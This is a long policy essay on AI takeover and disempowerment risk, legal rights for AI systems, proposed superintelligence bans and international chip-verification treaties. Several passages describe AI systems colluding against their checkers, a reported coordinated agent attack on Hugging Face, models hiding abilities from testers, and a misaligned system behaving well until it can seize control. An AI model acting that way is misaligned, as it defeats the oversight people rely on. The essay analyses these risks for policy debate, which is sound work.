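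Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They say superhuman speed, which makes machines unbeatable at chess, is no help in most areas of life. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because much of the outcome depends on chance, which no amount of calculation can remove. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They think tests in which a model gets people to give a £20 bonus to charity do not settle the question about persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway.

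The best support for this objection is that people already direct experts and organisations that know far more than they do in everyday life. Shareholders who could not run an airline can still replace its directors. A minister relies on officials who understand the tax code much better than he does. An engineer does not rule the family whose house she works on, even though the family cannot follow her calculations.

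These arrangements work because the expert has something to lose and other people can check the work. If the house collapses, the engineer may lose his licence, his savings and his friends' respect. A second engineer can check the drawings and has good reason to point out a mistake. Officials who see a minister deceived can resign or talk to a newspaper. The family doesn't need to understand the calculations if someone who does would suffer for getting them wrong or gain by exposing the error.

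Many competing AI systems might restrain one another in a similar way. Koçak and colleagues summarize the version of this argument that Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gave on the podcast. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that is at least as clever as any system trying to manipulate them and that would block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any one developer to keep a decisive lead.

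The technology commentator Prakash Narayanan (not the Narayanan of "normal technology") makes an economic version of the argument in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira. He calls AI a multiplayer game and argues that the market will stop any single AI from taking control of the future, because somebody has to pay for every data centre. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2050 at exactly zero, which is hard to take seriously as a probability, especially as he gives a 5% chance that silicon bodies will have replaced all human ones by then. But his point about payment is a good one, because a system that needs electricity and chips depends on whoever supplies them.

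### When the checkers are AIs too

The comparison with experts begins to fail when AI systems take over the checking. Suppose an auditor misses 10% of frauds. Adding a second auditor who is equally good and makes mistakes independently would reduce the share that goes undetected to 1%, but adding a copy of the first would leave it at 10%.

Auditors from different companies would fall between these extremes. Suppose nine-tenths of each one's misses come from a blind spot they share. A second auditor then reduces the share of missed frauds from 10% to about 9%, and adding more auditors can't bring it below 9%. Human checkers also share blind spots. Before the 2008 financial crisis, competing rating agencies made similar assumptions about American house prices, so a second agency's approval of a mortgage bond added little assurance. AI systems may share even more blind spots, because companies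 train them on much of the same text by similar methods.

Systems could also cooperate against the people they are supposed to protect. According to the essay *Is This the Singularity?*, hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The incident shows that adding agents does not necessarily add independent checks, though it is not evidence that rival companies' systems would cooperate, because these agents all ran the same company's model.

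Even if every AI system checks its rivals honestly, two of them could still disagree about the finance minister's pension plan. She could then only guess which was right or let another AI system choose, whereas a judge faced with two engineers who disagree can hear them both and, if necessary, appoint a third. Threatening to punish the systems would not help much either, unless they had something to lose.

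A balance of power also doesn't automatically help people who hold none of it. The barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215 limited what the king could do, but most English peasants remained unfree. Competing AI systems could likewise prevent any one of them from taking over while people lost influence over all of them. So competition is a reasonably good reason to doubt that a single system will seize control, but a much weaker reason to doubt gradual disempowerment or handover, which competition tends to speed up.

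Prakash Narayanan's point about payment has a similar limit. Whoever pays for the data centres has power over the systems in them, but the payers might eventually be a handful of companies that employ almost no one. This power protects ordinary people only if the companies need their money. Personal assistants, which some people hope will advise and defend citizens, would face the same problem if citizens had no leverage over the companies.

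### Would legal rights for AI systems keep the peace?

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could give AI systems something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they assume some systems will have goals that conflict with people's. People would have reason to switch such systems off, and the systems would have reason to prevent this. Each side would then have an incentive to strike first, even though both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A table of invented payoffs can illustrate it, with the people's payoff listed first in each cell.

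| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for people whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI, so each side ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

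Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. Contracts and property are different because they allow a long series of small trades, which a war would end. If trade is worth 0.2 a year to each side, and each values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, the whole series is worth 2. This raises the value of peace from 3 to 5, while a surprise attack is still worth 4, so neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still want to attack a partner who was about to attack, so peace also requires some trust.

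The argument gets weaker as people have less to offer. If trading with people is worth only 0.05 a year to the AI, the series is worth 0.5 and peace is worth 3.5, so attacking is better again. Comparative advantage suggests that some trade would always be worthwhile, but that trade could still be worth less than everything an attacker could take. Courts, too, can protect people's property only while the state behind them is stronger than the AI systems it judges.

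A court must be able to tell which AI system broke the law before it can punish one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that an agent can copy itself, merge with others or disappear when its task is done. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Each of its official acts would need the company's digital certificate, so a court could trace the act to the company and its owners.

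The three authors expect an A-corp's AI managers to share the certificate only with systems that have the same goals, because others could spend the company's money and computing power on goals of their own. Managers who shared it carelessly would eventually run out of both. The remaining managers would avoid breaking the law, even if they cared nothing for it, because paying damages would leave them with less for their own goals. This is a sensible way to deter fraud or negligence by AI agents. But it works only if courts can collect the damages, so it offers little protection against a system strong enough to defeat the state.

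Even if legal rights kept the peace, they would not prevent subordination. AI systems that could own property might come to own most of it and gain the political influence that goes with wealth. The owners of A-corps would keep their legal control, but they would have the same reason as other company directors to leave decisions to AI. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has already called for non-human corporations run by AI agents, according to a column by Senator Bernie Sanders in The Atlantic, which the Ukrainian site inshe.tv summarises.

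### Would good government by AI be bad?

Subordination might not matter much if the rulers were good. On one view, a government should be judged only by how well people's lives go under it. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that people should have whichever system produces the best results.

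This view is more attractive than it may sound. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so most citizens would give up very little practical control under AI rule. Many already accept judges and central bankers whom they cannot vote out. If AI ministers could prevent a war that elected ones would have blundered into, anyone who insisted on human rule would have to justify the resulting deaths. Someone living under a brutal dictator is already subordinate, and might be much better off under a benevolent AI.

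The main reply comes from Philip Pettit, who holds that the mere ability to interfere with someone is already domination. His example in *Republicanism* (1997) is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes all day. The slave is still not free, because he can do so only as long as the master allows it. *Just Freedom* (2014) applies this to Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife, Nora, and allows her nearly everything she wants, but the law and customs of the time would let him forbid any of it. She has to keep him in a good mood whether he demands it or not. As a simple test, Pettit suggests asking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

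Pettit objects to rulers, human or machine, only when the people they rule do not control them. A law does not dominate citizens, in his sense, if they control it on equal terms, even when it stops them from doing what they want. An AI tax office that parliament can overrule and courts can correct would therefore not dominate anyone.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer dispute this in their chapters of *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008). They think freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a person whose master will almost certainly leave her alone is nearly as free as someone with no master. AI strengthens their argument because engineers might be able to build a ruler that could never stop caring about people, whereas a kind human master may fall ill, lose his temper, or die and leave the estate to a cruel son.

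A ruler that can never become cruel may also be impossible to correct. It would still act on its own idea of what is good for people, or on its designers' idea. Suppose it believes that a long life matters most, and so bans mountaineering, motorcycles and rich food. Its subjects can explain that they would accept the risk, but if it disagrees, they cannot change the policy. The same problem arises with questions that future generations may see differently, such as how to bring up children or what people owe to animals.

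Even people who care only about welfare have reasons to want rulers they can remove. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill imagined a perfectly wise and benevolent despot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) and asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He thought people who decide nothing important would stop thinking about important things and be worse off for it.

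Mistakes also do more harm when nobody can remove whoever makes them. Suppose an AI government is excellent but has a 1% chance each year of going permanently wrong. It has a 61% chance of still being good after 50 years and a 37% chance after 100. If people could not remove it, a failure would spoil every year that followed instead of only some. The 1% is invented, and a lower risk would take longer to add up, but the risk would have to be extremely low to make an AI government that nobody could remove acceptable.

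Welfare is therefore a strong reason to let AI do much of the work of government where people can take that work back, but a poor reason to give up the power to take it back, unless keeping that power would do great harm. The strongest case for giving it up would be a danger that moved too quickly for people to deal with, such as a cyberattack, but governments could handle that by giving AI emergency powers that expire.

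### The people who welcome a successor

A few technologists accept that AI will displace humanity and think this would be good. In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines humanity's "mind children" and thought people should be ready "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, introduced a 2023 talk with the words "We should prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

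Others have said similar things with more reservations. Sam Altman, who much later called handing over control a terrible idea, wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He thought humanity would either die out as a branch of evolution or merge with machines, and that merging was probably the best outcome. According to Sanders, as relayed by inshe.tv, Elon Musk compared people in a 2026 post to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's operating system, and described superintelligence spreading to the stars as a great success for the bootloader. Sanders takes this to mean that Musk sees humanity as only a step towards digital superintelligence. When the investor Peter Thiel was asked in 2025 whether he wanted humanity to survive, he hesitated before agreeing that it should.

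These remarks rest on a serious argument that the value of a life doesn't depend on whether it is human. If machines could think more deeply and feel more joy than people, a future full of them might contain more good than one full of humans. Moravec and Sutton add that AI would be humanity's offspring, and parents usually hope their children will surpass them.

This depends on whether machines can feel anything. Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that AI models might be conscious but says that nobody knows, a point inshe.tv also relays from Sanders. If they are not conscious, a civilisation of machines could be extremely clever yet contain no happiness, and giving up humanity for it would be strange and irreversible.

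Even if the machines turned out to have rich inner lives, it would not follow that they should rule the people still alive. Parents can be delighted that a daughter is cleverer than they are without making her their guardian. The few companies that build such machines would also be deciding for everyone, while parents decide only for their own families.

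## What would a ban prohibit, and who supports one?

Supporters of a ban want to take that decision away from the companies. They generally agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but disagree on what counts as superintelligence and whether the ban should ever end. The definition matters because one version would outlaw no existing system, while a slightly looser one would outlaw most of what the leading laboratories sell.

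### The main proposals

The best-known proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no existing model does. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

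Public consent is an unusual condition, and it matters for subordination because the public could refuse a machine that scientists agreed was safe but that would leave people without bargaining power. The statement does not specify who would decide when either condition is met. Scientific consensus could mean agreement among 70% of researchers or 95%, and Americans might consent to a machine that Indians reject.

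The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no such conditions, so only another act of Congress could lift its ban. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 and Casar in the House as H.R. 10538, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it.

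A separate part of the bill would pause "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

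Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the loss of their permission to operate, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and could forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the offence. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms could apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as intentionally. Including reckless violations matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A company that ignored warning signs in one model and trained a larger one could be reckless even if it hoped to stay within the law.

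Congress would set the permanent ban itself, but much of the rest, including the pause, would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the head of the department. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the law could fill them quickly and approve weak rules.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill in September 2026. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government gives them time for debate, so they often serve mainly to make ministers take a position.

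ControlAI has also drafted legislation. Its earlier plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly by prohibiting some of the steps that could lead to it. The plan would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and systems whose abilities their developers cannot reliably bound in advance. An advantage of these rules is that inspectors could apply them long before anyone built a superintelligence.

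### Would a current model already be illegal?

Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. Their 3 September summary covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their 23 September announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

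To see how much this changes, suppose an agency tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work and compares it with three sorts of people.

| The model compared with | Better | About equal | Worse | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 75 | 10 | 15 | Illegal | Illegal |
| A typical professional in each field | 35 | 25 | 40 | Probably illegal | Legal |
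| The best person in each field | 5 | 10 | 85 | Unclear | Legal |

Whether a model is legal depends on who "human" refers to. Under the earlier wording, 60 of 100 fields would probably count as a broad range, and a prosecutor could argue that even 15 do. Under the later wording, the ban covers a model only if it is strictly better in at least 51.

OpenAI's Astra is a good test case because the company released it on the day the sponsors announced their ban. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so, but the earlier definition doesn't require a system that powerful. Models of this kind translate, write programs, summarise contracts and solve mathematics problems at least as well as most adults. That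 is a broad range of tasks in any ordinary sense, so Astra would very probably have been illegal under the wording of 3 September.

The later wording makes the question much harder. Astra probably still outperforms a typical adult in most kinds of mental desk work. It probably does not outperform professionals in most kinds, although the evidence, such as the research case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, comes from older models. The answer could also change within a year without any change in the law.

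A judge would first have to choose a comparison group. The proposal is a statute, and engineers could go to prison for misreading it, so it has to be more exact than a petition. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and Landes says the proposal still needs, among other things, a definition that would survive constitutional scrutiny.

The change from "match" to "exceed" also weakens the ban's protection against subordination. Full automation requires only machines that work as well as people at no higher cost. The earlier wording would have forbidden such machines if they could do a broad range of mental work. The later wording permits a machine that equals people at every task without surpassing them at any, even though employers could use it to replace all their workers. Such an exact match is unlikely, because machines tend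 to surpass people at some tasks while failing at others. Still, a company could comply with the ban by keeping a model below human level in half of all fields, and the ban would not protect workers in the other half.

The definition based on disempowerment avoids the comparison with people but is even harder to test. Nobody can run an experiment to see whether a system could overthrow a government. An agency would have to infer this from smaller abilities, such as whether the system can break into computers or deceive its operators, and experts already disagree about what those abilities together would let a system do.

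The bill therefore also names "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six and points out that a system with even one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, including inside a company. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others concern hacking, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

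What is legal would depend far more on these traits than on the definitions of superintelligence. The sponsors state in their announcement that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use, as Reason argues. The deception trait might cover even more systems, since a chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human. According to Tom's Guide, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is probably right about a simple program that answers questions on train times, but it offers much less reassurance that ChatGPT or Claude would stay legal.

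The sponsors might not regard this as a mistake. Casar said that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. According to the sponsors' 3 September summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by changing it. But the bill would probably affect present machines, which matters to people who support a ban on superintelligence because they think it would affect only future ones.

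### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers can define a ban by what a system can do, how much computation went into training it, or how its developers did their research. The US bill uses all three.

| Line drawn by | What it catches wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Broadly skilled models that pose little danger | Abilities that testers fail to find, or that a model hides |
| Training compute | Old or inefficient models that newer ones have overtaken | Small models with better methods, and gains made after training |
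| Research method | Coding assistants, and AI tools used for safety research | Dangerous systems that people build with little help from AI |

Compute is the easiest to measure. About 10,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. That is far beyond a university laboratory or a small firm, so the threshold would not affect most AI research. But 10²⁵ operations is roughly the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at that scale by June 2025. A pause with this trigger would therefore stop work on the leading models and also on successors to models that are now well behind them.

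The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Its threshold is ten times higher, covering systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same chips about ten months. The bill lets the responsible secretary propose a new definition by rule. That makes it easier to keep up with the technology but gives an official considerable power over what the law covers. Any fixed threshold will also let more capable systems through as methods improve, which is mainly a problem for enforcement.

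Another of Sanders's bills, proposed in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors would not need to measure models, because they can easily see a building site. But they cannot tell from the site whether the computers will train a superintelligence or run a hospital's booking system. Companies could also keep using the data centres they already have.

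A ban on research methods would mainly target recursive self-improvement (RSI). Casar posted "Ban RSI" in early November, and in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" that would address only RSI, according to Reason. The day before his post, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

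This approach appeals to people who fear losing control of the speed of change, because it addresses that speed directly. But it is easy to evade. Suppose AI carries out 95 of the 100 steps in building a new model and people do the other five. A company could say that people had built it, and could add a person to approve each of the 95 steps if the law required one. Like the insurer's reviewers, those people might approve nearly everything. Forbidding any use of AI in research would stop this, but it would also forbid the tools engineers use to find faults in models.

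Compute seems the best way to decide which developers an agency should inspect, but a poor way to decide what should be permanently illegal, since a number of operations is not dangerous in itself. A workable ban would probably have to use compute to trigger inspections, and published tests for specific abilities to decide what developers may build. The US bill takes a similar approach by listing precursor traits, but traits such as "deceive humans" would need much narrower wording.

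### What the polls measure

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, so it is much better evidence of support for the statement's conditional prohibition than for the Sanders bill.

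In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, conducted for ControlAI and reported by Time magazine, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" models, and 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. So at least 27% supported the safety law but not the ban. When Gallup asked Americans the same year to choose between rules and speed, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules.

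Campaigners for restrictions commissioned the first two of these polls, though Gallup's results suggest that the support they found is at least partly real. A greater weakness is that the questions mention few drawbacks of restrictions. Someone who wants proof of safety may feel differently about a law that delays a new medicine or takes away the chatbot she uses at work. The polls are good evidence that most people want AI companies under some control, but much weaker evidence that a majority would keep supporting a ban once it affected them.

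Landes, citing Tom's Hardware, reports that Americans voted on about 45 local data centre measures in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. Those concerns give councils a reason to block a data centre, but the votes don't show that the same people want Congress to ban the development of advanced AI.

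### Support and opposition in Washington

Some of the people building AI want the government to stop them. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill and thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks the present path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support is notable because it conflicts with their employers' commercial interests. But they are a few employees of companies with thousands of staff, and they volunteered their views, so we can't infer what most of their colleagues think.

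In Congress, support comes mainly from the left of the Democratic Party. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that progressives consider the ban a top priority for Congress and for the party's potential presidential candidates. Some on the right are also interested. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Republicans including Bannon, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and Casar thinks his narrower bill on self-improvement might win Republican votes.

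Other politicians and groups want strict rules but not this ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He opposes letting companies instead make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry does.

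President Trump opposes the ban. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported. He sees AI as a race with China and said, according to Roll Call, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." He also attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, after which Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban. Both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill were still in committee. They lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his that month. A Democratic majority would make a hearing or a vote much more likely, but it would not be enough to pass the bill, because 60 of the 100 senators normally have to agree to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters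 would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Without many Republican votes, a ban is very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

### Would accidents build support for a ban?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne worry that safety work might make a ban less likely, because it prevents small disasters that would alert the public to the risk of a larger one. They suggest that campaigners might do better to let these accidents happen and use them to persuade currently indifferent people to support a ban on dangerous research.

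Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents* (Philosophy of AI), raise moral and practical objections to letting an accident happen so that it leads to a ban. Campaigners would be allowing serious harm to people for a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. The accident would also have to be large enough to prompt a ban but small enough that a ban could still help. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could describe the fault as a technical problem they could fix. If it nearly destroyed civilisation, a ban might come too late. And there may be no warning at all if a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to take control.

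The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of summer 2026 partly support this. They alarmed lawmakers, and the announcement of the Sanders-Casar bill cites AI's ability to hack into computers. But the incidents did not settle the argument, because supporters of a ban could interpret them as a loss of control, while opponents could attribute them to faulty test environments.

The incidents also suggest that nobody needs to allow accidents deliberately, since they happened at companies that were spending money to prevent them. Campaigners can try to prevent every accident and still have a bill ready for those that happen anyway. Doing so would make them more credible, because it is hard to condemn a company for an accident one hoped would happen.

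### Would lost jobs?

Sterri and Skjelbred think unrest over lost jobs is a better route to a ban. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a fault that engineers can fix, and it affects people who take no interest in AI safety. Trade unions already have members, money and contacts abroad, so they might pressure many governments at once. Small businesses that could not compete with AI might join them. Together they could demand a freeze on frontier research to save jobs, and the freeze would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

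This requires sudden job losses. If automation is gradual, some people find other work, governments offer small concessions, and those who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," Sterri and Skjelbred write. They therefore suggest, as a short-run strategy, supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects. A footnote gives labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and universal basic income as examples.

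Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the strategy is ethically dubious but consider it less dubious than allowing accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines if they give proper notice. That comparison seems too generous, since a firm that automates to cut costs does not usually want its former staff to suffer, whereas this strategy works only if the displaced workers suffer. The plan would also have to stay secret, because workers would be unlikely to follow a movement that had helped to put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this problem and leave open whether anyone could overcome it.

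They also name several ways it could go wrong. Unemployed experts might be more willing to help terrorists, angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and unstable governments might be more likely to go to war. Any of these would make an international ban harder to reach. AI might also become dangerous before it displaces many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will not keep paying for larger models unless companies earn money from the present ones, so they expect wide use to come first. But companies can earn a great deal without causing mass unemployment, and investors have been willing to pay for expected profits as well as current ones.

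So far, employment has changed in a way that is unlikely to start a movement. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff. Applicants who are not hired have no workplace in which to organise and may never know whether AI was the reason.

Timing is an even greater problem. Sterri and Skjelbred would wait until automation, or the reasonable expectation of it, was widespread enough to cause anger. If they waited for jobs to disappear, workers would already have lost the leverage to demand a ban. Fear of automation would be more useful to campaigners than actual job losses, and they can appeal to it without anyone becoming unemployed, as the screenwriters did in 2023.

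Instead of a ban on superintelligence, a union might also accept limits on replacing its members, or a share of the profits, and leave laboratories free to continue their research. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban only on deployment could be dangerous, because companies might go on improving models in private and release them all at once when the ban ended. A labour movement could win that kind of ban if its leaders focused on jobs and left research to the experts.

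## What would it take to enforce a ban across countries?

A freeze on AI research in one country would not stop laboratories elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A ban meant to last decades would therefore have to cover nearly every country, and each government would need a way to verify that the others were complying.

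A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, contains a draft treaty with 15 articles. They concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign it yet, but the draft is detailed enough to show where enforcement would be easy and where it might fail.

### From counting chips to punishing breaches

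A finished AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make, so most draft agreements would control the chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would have to act before training, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and once it exists, a government may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Barnett also helped write the MIRI draft, so the two papers are not independent.

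New chips are the easiest to count because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the memory they need. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop production. In the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, compares the chip industry to the largely traceable process of making nuclear weapons.

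Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million chips into China.

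The draft would give governments 120 days to move every sizeable group of chips into declared data centres and list them in a register. They would update the register every 90 days. The standard unit is the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and a group counts as sizeable if it is faster than 16 of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models, but they would need permission to move the chips.

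The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would both be present at the data centre and would check the code beforehand. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three other drafts. One would ban runs above 10²⁵, and the other two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban runs above 10²⁷. The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model.

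Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the work that the operator said it had done. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much more communication between them than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these methods would be technically sufficient at declared sites, since inspectors could always order a shutdown. They deliberately leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could be severe if the data centre ran a country's banks.

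For undeclared sites, the draft adopts the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council that orders these inspections would initially consist of the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. This is a serious weakness, because the two countries best able to cheat could each block inspections of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it.

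The draft partly makes up for this by relying on spies and informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Informants would get protection from dismissal and prosecution, and asylum for themselves and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates programmes for informants as highly feasible within a year. That seems right for an engineer at a Californian company but optimistic for one at a Chinese military base, who would have to get abroad to claim asylum.

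Punishment would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. A small country might well believe such threats, but they would be much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons, which both leading AI powers have.

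### How many hidden chips would break the limit?

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's advertised speed, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. Sixteen chips would take about five years.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How easily others could find them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Very hard to hide; draws as much power as a small city |
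| 10,000 | 3 days | Satellites usually reveal the large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 9½ months | Fits in a 12-metre shipping container |
| 16 | 5 years | Looks like ordinary office equipment |

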